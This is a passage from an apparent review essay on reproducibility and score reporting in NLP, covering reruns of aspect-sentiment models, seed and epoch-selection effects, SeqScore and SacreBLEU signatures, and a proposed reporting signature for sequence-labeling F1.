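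Even two joint scores on Rest14 may therefore come from different test sets, but data preparation can't explain every difference. RoBERTa-large scored 0.474 on the joint task in Dukić and Šnajder's experiments, while BERT+TFM, built on the older BERT, scored 0.749 in Lebmeier's. Light training probably lowered RoBERTa's score on CoNLL-2003, and it is a more likely cause of this large gap than data preparation, especially as Rest14 has far fewer training sentences.

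### Six models on five datasets

Four of Lebmeier's models judge the polarity of given terms. MGATN is a recurrent network, an older type of model that reads a sentence word by word. The other three (CapsNet-BERT, RGAT-BERT and LCF-ATEPC) build on BERT. BERT+TFM and GRACE perform the joint task.

The five datasets are the restaurant and laptop reviews from 2014, MAMS, and two versions of ARTS. Every sentence in MAMS has at least two terms with different polarities. ARTS alters the 2014 test sentences, for example by changing "Tasty burgers" to "Terrible burgers", to test whether a model relies on the right words.

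For the 2014 reviews, Lebmeier randomly split the training data five times, with 90% for training and 10% for validation. Each model was run five times on each split, giving 25 scores per model. Lebmeier then tested the same trained models on ARTS. MAMS has its own validation set, so each model was run five times on that dataset.

| Model and score | Rest14, reported | Rest14, rerun | Change | Laptops, reported | Laptops, rerun | Change |
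|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGATN, accuracy | 81.25 | 74.05 ± 1.14 | −7.20 | 75.39 | 64.14 ± 1.49 | −11.25 |
| RGAT-BERT, accuracy | 86.68 | 82.50 ± 0.86 | −4.18 | 80.94 | 75.85 ± 1.13 | −5.09 |
| CapsNet-BERT, accuracy | 85.93 | 83.89 ± 1.13 | −2.04 | – | 77.32 ± 1.41 | – |
| LCF-ATEPC, accuracy | 86.77 | 82.46 ± 1.13 | −4.31 | 80.97 | 76.36 ± 1.62 | −4.61 |
| BERT+TFM, joint micro F1 | 73.98 | 74.91 ± 0.91 | +0.93 | 60.80 | 63.95 ± 1.03 | +3.15 |
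| GRACE, joint micro F1 | 77.26 | 77.87 ± 0.76 | +0.61 | 70.71 | 69.31 ± 1.21 | −1.40 |

The rerun scores are means and standard deviations over the 25 runs. Eight of the eleven means are below the published score, and the ranking of the models also changes. CapsNet-BERT has the third-best published accuracy on Rest14 but the best in the rerun.

The gaps are larger in macro F1 than in accuracy. On Rest14, RGAT-BERT loses 7.6 points of macro F1 and 4.2 points of accuracy, and LCF-ATEPC loses 7.1 and 4.3. Negative and neutral terms each make up 17.5% of the test set, but each class has a one-third weight in macro F1, so errors on them tend to lower macro F1 more than accuracy.

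On MAMS, CapsNet-BERT came within 0.4 points of its published accuracy, while RGAT-BERT fell 4.7 points short. On ARTS, under a strict measure that requires a model to get every variant of a sentence right, CapsNet-BERT's published scores are 55.4 for restaurants and 25.9 for laptops, but Lebmeier got 27.5 and 42.0. Lebmeier notes that the published scores look as if the two datasets were swapped. A swap would bring the restaurant scores within 1.6 points of each other but still leave a gap of 13 points for laptops.

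### Tracing the differences

Lebmeier lists several possible reasons for the gaps but didn't test them separately. Only some of them concern evaluation.

| Source | Case | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | RGAT-BERT's own accuracy function disagreed with the standard one, so Lebmeier replaced it | Not reported |
| Evaluation | It was unclear whether BERT+TFM's published F1 was micro or macro | 7.4 points between the two on Rest14 |
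| Seeds and splits | 25 runs per model | Standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.1 points on Rest14 |
| Splits | CapsNet-BERT's mean accuracy on Rest14 ranged from 82.8 to 84.7 | 1.9 points, partly from seeds |
| Data version | Lebmeier removed duplicates and conflict terms and corrected term positions | Not measured |
| Software | MGATN came from a public collection, not from its developers, and RGAT-BERT used a different grammar parser | Not measured |

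If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 25 runs should be about two standard deviations above the mean. For CapsNet-BERT on Rest14, that would be about 86.1, slightly above the published 85.93, so the whole gap could come from comparing a published best run with a reproduced mean. This could also explain the gap for GRACE on laptops, where Lebmeier's best run beat the published score. For RGAT-BERT, the best run should reach only about 84.2, which is 2.5 points below the published score. Luck with seeds and splits is therefore unlikely to explain its gap, and even less likely to explain MGATN's.

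BERT+TFM's gain on laptops is also hard to explain. Removing sentences without terms left 411 of the 800 laptop test sentences, which should raise precision but can't raise recall. Yet recall rose by 3.9 points and precision by 2.2. Training only on sentences that contain terms could raise recall, because it may lead the model to mark more words.

In the thesis, Lebmeier found that no split was consistently better for all models and concluded that the choice of split might not matter. The later *On the Current State of Reproducibility and Reporting of Uncertainty* (Lebmeier, Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2022) treats splits as more important, reporting "notable uncertainty" that depends on them. It again finds that most results fell short of the published ones.

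### Choosing the epoch on the test set

Another possible cause is how researchers decide when to stop training. A model's test score goes up and down from one pass through the training data (an epoch) to the next, so picking the epoch with the best test score inflates the result. Mukherjee, Shetty and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility, Replicability and Beyond*, reran six polarity models and couldn't tell from the original papers whether this had happened. They therefore tried choosing the epoch on the test set and, separately, on 15% of the training data. In the second case, they then retrained on all the training data for the chosen number of epochs.

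| Model | Published accuracy on Rest14 | Epoch chosen on test set | Epoch chosen on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAE-LSTM | 77.20 | 73.71 | 73.29 |
| RAM | 80.23 | 78.21 | 76.36 |
| IAN | 78.60 | 76.80 | 76.52 |
| BERT-SPC | 84.46 | 85.04 | 84.23 |
| BERT-AEN | 83.12 | 81.73 | 80.07 |
| LCF-BERT | 87.14 | 85.94 | 84.20 |

These are means of five runs. Choosing the epoch on the test set instead of on held-out data added an average of 1.1 points on Rest14 and 1.8 on the laptop reviews. LCF-BERT adds to BERT a mechanism that focuses on words near the aspect term. Its published lead over BERT-SPC, a plain BERT baseline, is 2.7 points on Rest14. That lead shrinks to 0.9 when the epoch for both models is chosen on the test set, and disappears when it is chosen on held-out data.

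The abstract reports an average drop of 4–5% relative to the published accuracies. This is 3.2 percentage points averaged over both datasets. About half of the drop comes from choosing the epoch properly. The rest could come from unstated training settings or from the code, since Mukherjee and colleagues used the same public code collection that Lebmeier took MGATN from.

### Best runs and mean runs

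Moore and Rayson (2018), in *Bringing replication and reproduction together with generalisability in NLP*, measured the effect of random seeds more directly. They rebuilt three recurrent models that predict the sentiment of a tweet towards a given target, and trained each with 30 different seeds on the same data split.

| Model | Mean macro F1 of 30 runs | Best of 30 runs | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
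| LSTM | 60.69 | 64.34 | 64.70 |
| TDLSTM | 65.63 | 67.04 | 69.00 |
| TCLSTM | 65.23 | 67.66 | 69.50 |

The best runs are within two points of the published scores, while the means are 3.4 to 4.3 points lower. TCLSTM scores higher than TDLSTM on the best run but lower on the mean, so a comparison based on one run per model could put either one ahead.

In another reproduction, Moore and Rayson found that not scaling the input features to a common range can change results by about a third, a far larger effect than that of the seed. The original paper didn't mention this scaling step.

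Reruns can produce higher scores as well as lower ones. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) counts eight of Moore and Rayson's scores as better than the originals and six as worse. Lower scores are more common overall. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites a large analysis in which 59% of reproduced scores were worse and 14% matched exactly.

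Independent reruns of aspect models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, but some new papers publish their own repeated runs. *Dependency Reasoning for Aspect Sentiment Quadruple Prediction* (2026) gives main F1 scores of 54.47 and 64.10 on restaurant reviews from the 2015 and 2016 competitions. These are the best of five seeds, which the paper describes as in line with the single-run scores of competing papers. The means are 54.28 and 64.00, so reporting the best seed adds at most 0.2 points, though no single seed achieved both best scores.

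### Rerunning a model and reading its code

A rerun shows how much a score varies and whether the released code can still produce it, but it may not show why a score differs. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026), a replication of a detector for machine-written text, missed the original F1 scores by 0.8 to 7.0 points. It could only suggest causes such as different data splits, stopping rules and feature extraction.

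A rerun can also reproduce a mistake. If InstructABSA's original code accepts partial matches, running it again should give a score close to 92.76, and the reproduction would look successful. Only someone who reads the scoring function, or scores the output with another program, would notice the difference from exact matching.

Reading the code is also a safer way to identify an unstated metric than comparing scores, because the scoring function shows which average the program computes, whatever the seed. Lebmeier concluded that BERT+TFM's published scores were micro F1 because they were closer to the rerun's micro scores than to its macro scores. This is convincing on Rest14, where the published 73.98 is one point from the micro mean and more than six from the macro mean. The evidence is weaker on laptops, where the published 60.80 is about three points from each.

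But reading the code rarely shows how much a choice affects the score. Dukić and Šnajder found the 64-token limit this way in the LS-unLLaMA code, and the limit's effect on the score is still unknown. For RGAT-BERT, the two methods could be combined by scoring one set of saved predictions with both the original accuracy function and the standard one. This would show how much of the 4.2-point gap on Rest14 comes from evaluation. The rest would have to come from the training, the data or the parser.

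## What a paper should report

Most readers have neither a system's predictions nor the time to study its code, so they depend on the paper's description of the scoring. For NER, Palen-Michel and colleagues give the most specific advice on what to describe, in five guidelines published with their scorer, SeqScore. They expect many readers to find the guidelines obvious, and in a footnote they invite those readers to pick ten NER papers and count how many demonstrably follow the guidelines.

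### SeqScore's five guidelines

1. **Name the labeling scheme.** The same labels can stand for different spans under different schemes, and a scheme's name may not settle the matter. Lignos and colleagues found two versions of IOB, the scheme of the original CoNLL-2003 files. One uses B only between adjacent names of the same type, and the other also uses it between adjacent names of different types.
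2. **Use a scorer from outside the system, and name it.** A toolkit's own scorer may follow undocumented rules, as the one in NCRF++ did.
3. **State the repair method.** Begin and discard repair give different scores for the same output, by about half a point in the CoNLL-2003 experiments.
4. **Check that the reference labels follow the scheme.** If the reference contains a stray I label, discard repair deletes a name from the reference itself. Two teams with different repair rules then score against different answers.
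5. **Use good statistical practices.** Palen-Michel and colleagues leave the details open because practices change, but they ask for a distribution of scores instead of a single one. Only about two thirds of the papers they surveyed made clear how many runs there were and whether the score was an average or the best.

Following the fourth guideline uncovers real problems. When Lignos and colleagues checked a mix of old and new datasets, ten passed unchanged, but three contained improper label sequences that needed repair. Another had "BPER" instead of "B-PER". In a Sindhi dataset, some lines had a word but no label and others had a label but no word, and the team judged it unusable.

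### What the guidelines leave out

The five guidelines cover the step from labels to spans. They don't cover which average a paper reports, although a scorer may print several, or what happens before the scorer receives the labels. A paper could follow all five without reporting which word pieces count, the maximum input length, how many test inputs exceeded it, or whether names beyond the cutoff count as missed. The guidelines also omit whether the system was trained on the validation data. This affects the system and not the scorer, but a reader comparing two systems needs to know it.

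Palen-Michel and colleagues found that one scorer they tested gave no warning when the output and the reference had different lengths, and they remark that researchers often truncate sentences by accident. SeqScore requires the two files to contain the same text, and users can't turn this check off. The check stops a run if only the predictions were truncated. If a script has also truncated the reference, as Hugging Face's example scripts do, the texts match and the check passes.

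### The version string in SacreBLEU

SeqScore's developers took inspiration from machine translation, where researchers had a similar problem with BLEU. This score measures how many short word sequences in a translation, usually of up to four words, also occur in a human reference translation. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, took one system's output from a 2017 translation competition and prepared both it and the reference in several common ways before scoring.

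| Preparation of output and reference | German to English | English to Turkish | English to Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokenizer, run by the user | 31.2 | 18.5 | 22.2 |
| The same, with compounds split | 31.7 | 18.7 | 22.6 |
| The competition scorer's own tokenizer | 33.0 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| The same, ignoring capital letters | 34.2 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| Standard tokenizer, rare words masked | 31.4 | 20.6 | 25.4 |

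The first three rows differ by 1.8 points for German to English and by about one point on average over twelve translation directions. Post considers these differences larger than many of the gains that papers report. The last row simulates a script accidentally replacing rare words in the reference with a placeholder, so that two different rare words match. Post had made a related mistake himself, when an early version of his workflow processed the reference and shifted scores by half a point.

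Scores also depend on the number of reference translations and the version of the test set. Adding a second reference translation raised one English-to-Finnish BLEU score from 22.04 to 25.25. The 2014 English-to-German test set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. Post tried to work out the settings behind the BLEU scores in seven influential papers and couldn't determine them for four.

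His program, SacreBLEU, addresses the problem by downloading the reference translations itself, so users never have to handle them, and by printing a string of settings to copy into the paper.

The string consists of short codes joined by plus signs, and two BLEU scores with identical strings are comparable. In Post's example, "c.mixed" means that capital letters count, "l.en-de" means that the translation is from English to German, and "#.1" means that there is one reference translation. "s.exp" is the method for smoothing zero counts, "t.wmt14" is the test set, "tok.13a" is the tokenizer, and the last field is the program's version.

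Post's example to follow was research on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Parsing researchers also use an F1 over labeled spans and face similar choices, such as whether to count punctuation. They agreed on one program, evalb, with a settings file that specifies these choices. Post credits it with almost thirty years of comparable scores.

### How widely researchers adopted it

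*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that the use of SacreBLEU was growing but still far from universal. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier work. Some compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools, and many left out the version string.

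Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) later reported a higher count in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*. Of 341 papers with BLEU scores from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023, 183 (54%) referred to SacreBLEU. The share that printed the string is probably lower, since the count included any paper that referred to the tool.

Adoption also varies between subfields. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) reviewed 14 papers on translation that uses written labels for signs, and only four gave enough information about how they calculated BLEU. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) printed full strings for its two metrics, so the practice continues.

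The idea has also spread to COMET, a neural network that scores translations. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that an outdated version of the software scored the same English-to-Chinese translations 0.911 instead of 0.862. At least 50 of the 417 papers they checked didn't specify which COMET model they used. Their tool, sacreCOMET, prints a string with the versions of Python and COMET, the numerical precision and the model.

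### A signature for sequence labeling

An equivalent line for an F1 score on CoNLL-2003 could look like this, with invented values for a hypothetical system:

```
F1|data:conll03-en-test|ref:5648|avg:micro|unit:span|match:exact|piece:first|enc:BIO|fix:discard|max:128|cut:8|lost:14-missed|ctx:sentence|train:train|pick:dev|runs:5-mean|scorer:seqeval-1.2.2
```

| Field | Meaning | Other possible values |
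|---|---|---|
| data | Test set and version | rest14-test |
| ref | Reference units that the scorer counted | 1134 for the terms in Rest14 |
| avg | Average over types | macro-of-F1s, F1-of-means |
| unit | What the scorer counts | word, piece, character |
| match | What makes a prediction correct | overlap, similarity-0.6 |
| piece | Which pieces of a split word supply its label | all, vote |
| enc | Labeling scheme | IOB, BIOES |
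| fix | Repair of improper sequences | begin, none |
| max | Maximum input length in tokens | 64, 512, uncut |
| cut | Test inputs that exceeded the maximum | 0 |
| lost | Reference spans beyond the cut, and their treatment | 14-dropped |
| ctx | Text the model could read | document, window-512 |
| train | Data the model trained on | train+dev |
| pick | How the researchers chose the final model | last-epoch, test |
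| runs | Number of runs and the result reported | 5-best |
| scorer | Program and version | conlleval, seqscore |

A reader can use the "ref" field to detect missing or extra reference spans without seeing any code. The CoNLL-2003 test set has 5,648 names, so any other count in a span-level score shows that the reference was changed. If the scorer had dropped the 14 lost spans in the example, the field would read 5634. On Rest14, plain extraction should give 1,134. A count of 1,120 would suggest that someone removed the "conflict" terms, and a count near 1,328 would suggest that the scorer counts a placeholder for each sentence without a term.

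To be comparable, two scores need the same values in the fields that define the measurement. These are the fields from "data" to "match", plus "fix" if the models can produce improper sequences. The fields for input length, context and training data describe the systems, so they may differ, and the reader can see from them which differences the comparison includes.

Unlike SacreBLEU, a sequence-labeling scorer can fill in only part of the line. It can record the average, the matching rule and the number of reference spans. If it loads the original test set itself, it can also count the words that have no prediction, and the names among them. But it can't determine whether the model was trained on the validation data, so the training script or the researcher has to supply that. Either one should enter "unknown" for a missing value so that readers don't mistake a gap for a default.

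The next table matches the cases from the earlier sections with the fields that would have alerted a reader.

| Case | Fields | In SeqScore's guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini leads the Sanskrit benchmark by micro F1, MuRIL by macro F1 | avg | No |
| Hugging Face's course code can score either words or word pieces | unit, piece | No |
| NCRF++'s own scorer adds half a point on CoNLL-2003 | fix, scorer | Yes |
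| The LS-unLLaMA code cuts inputs at 64 tokens | max, cut, lost | No |
| The systems with 0.946 and 0.941 read text outside the sentence | ctx, train | No |
| InstructABSA's 92.76 may include partial matches and placeholders | match, ref | In part (external scorer) |
| Reruns of aspect-sentiment models fall short of published scores | pick, runs | In part (statistics) |

Some of these papers disclosed the relevant fact, but such details can get lost when others copy the score, as happened with BERT's use of document context. A short string is easier to copy along with the score than a sentence in an appendix.

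The last row shows the limits of a signature. A signature would reveal a best-of-five score or an epoch chosen on the test set, but a gap between scores can also come from the parser, the data or the code, and a line of settings cannot cover all of them.

### Publishing the predictions

A signature records how the researchers scored their system. If they also publish its predictions, readers can score it in other ways. For CoNLL-2003, the predictions are a text file of about 46,000 lines, with one label per word. If a license forbids republishing the news stories, the researchers can publish the labels alone, in the original order.

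The file should contain the model's labels for the full test set, before any repair. Words cut off by a length limit need their own mark, since an O would look like a prediction. For a generative model, the file should contain the raw text of each answer, so others can apply their own rules for finding the names in the sentence.

With this file, anyone can calculate micro and macro F1, try both repair rules, or count the names beyond the truncation point. They can also test whether the lead over another system is statistically significant. Marie and colleagues point out that a copied score can't be tested this way, because the output behind it isn't available.

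Rescoring outputs with a different metric can change which system comes out ahead. In a 2020 Japanese-to-English translation competition, one system led another by 1.1 BLEU points. Marie and colleagues rescored the submitted translations with chrF, which compares sequences of characters and agrees better with human judgments. The second system, which human evaluators had ranked first, then led by an insignificant margin.

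Individual outputs can also reveal errors that an average score doesn't show. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three language models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of evaluation results, and compared the new scores with the official ones example by example. On one benchmark, the two sets of records contained different test examples even though both came from the same recipe, which the team traced to a change in the order of the data rows. On another, one model's official answers were empty and scored zero, while its rerun produced text and scored slightly higher.

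Published predictions let readers check whether the reported score is right and look for new problems. A checklist covers only the problems its designers thought of, and readers have to trust that it was filled in correctly. Checklists are unlikely to include a question about empty answers or the order of data rows, for example.

Predictions still can't entirely replace the signature, because they don't show what data the model was trained on, how much context it received, or how the researchers chose the final epoch. Readers also can't calculate the score over word pieces from whole-word labels, so comparing the two scores requires a second file with a label for every piece.

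### Checklists and reporting schemes

The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, has authors fill in a "Responsible NLP" checklist, with questions about whether they reported the settings of evaluation packages and whether a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. These questions are useful but general, so an author who has written "we used seqeval" may answer yes to the first without reporting the repair mode, how word pieces were handled or the length limit.

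Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 address evaluations of general language models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed with 23 experts, for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting, including the SeqScore paper, and presents a design for a short summary card for each model. Every Eval Ever is a common file format and a public database of results.

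| Scheme | Scorer | Prompt | Answer extraction | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Scoring method, grading criteria, any model used as a grader | How testers elicited the answers | No separate question in the summary checklist | No separate question in the summary checklist |
| Dhar and colleagues | Metric, and how scores are aggregated | Prompting set-up for each score | How outputs are processed | No column on the card |
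| Batzner and colleagues | Metric, its type and its range | Optional, stored with each answer | Optional raw outputs | Optional field |

The limit in Every Eval Ever applies to the text a model generates. It matters for generative NER models because if the output is cut off, the names at the end of the list are lost. A scheme for NER would also need to include the input limit.

The cards by Dhar and colleagues also show how much a short form can leave unspecified. Their card for the model OLMo 2 lists the metric for DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, as "F1" without defining it further. The card for another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, lists no metric for six of eleven benchmarks.

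The largest-scale figures on reporting compliance come from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that flags missing information in public evaluation records. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 95.6% lacked the maximum number of tokens and 93.9% lacked the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported on, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them.

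These figures describe database records, many of which come from leaderboards. A setting may be missing from the record but present in a paper's appendix, so papers could report settings more often than the 95.6% figure suggests. A reader who finds the score on a leaderboard still doesn't see the setting.

These compliance rates also depend on how they are averaged. In the Every Eval Ever database, only 2% of records name the platform that ran the model (a micro average), but the figure is 27% if each of the 31 source formats counts equally (a macro average). The difference comes from a few large sources that rarely name the platform.

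### Old scores, fixed scorers and unchecked forms

Better reporting doesn't help with scores that are already published. If a 2021 paper left out its repair rule and its predictions are lost, a signature on a 2026 paper can't make their scores comparable. Marie and colleagues recommend against comparing copied scores unless a tool guarantees comparability. Where the old model is available, researchers can rerun it and score both systems the same way. Otherwise, they can score their own system under each plausible rule. If it beats the old score under all of them, the missing scoring detail doesn't affect which system ranks higher.

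A second objection is that a standard scorer can keep a poor metric in use. BLEU appears in 98.8% of the papers that Marie and colleagues examined, although other researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics in the same decade. At the conferences covered, 89% of those new metrics never appeared in another translation paper. SacreBLEU can't have caused this, since BLEU was just as dominant before 2018. The program also calculates chrF, but it makes BLEU scores easier to compare, which gives researchers another reason to keep reporting them.

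Cavalin and colleagues make a sharper version of this argument. By default, SacreBLEU pools the counts from all sentences before calculating the score. In their experiments, pooled scores correlated with expert ratings of translation systems at 0.43, compared with 0.78 for the mean of sentence scores. They conclude that researchers should stop using pooled scores.

Their result looks more like a programming error than a flaw in SacreBLEU. They also drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 sentences from each test set, calculated a pooled score for each sample, and averaged the results. This average should be close to the pooled score on the full test set, but the two had a correlation of only 0.53. They found, too, that a pooled score for a whole test set was hardly more informative than a score for one sentence. Both findings would make sense if the program had scored only one sentence each time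 it ran.

The paper prints a SacreBLEU string, which has no field for the number of sentences, so it would be the same with or without such an error. A count like the "ref" field in the NER signature would show whether the error occurred. For NER, a signature is also less likely to entrench one metric than a single compulsory scorer is, because it can record a partial-match or macro F1 as easily as the usual F1.

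The third objection is that authors can fill in a form carelessly and nobody will notice. Reuel and colleagues add that forms that evaluators must complete by hand have never been widely used, so their tool extracts the information automatically. This is also a reason to prefer a string printed by the scorer to a questionnaire. Where researchers must type in values, reviewers could at least check them against the released code.

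Conferences could check reported scores if authors uploaded their predictions with the paper. A script could recalculate F1 against the official test set and compare it with the number in the results table. This would catch shortened reference annotations or an unusual matching rule before publication, even if the authors didn't know their code contained one.
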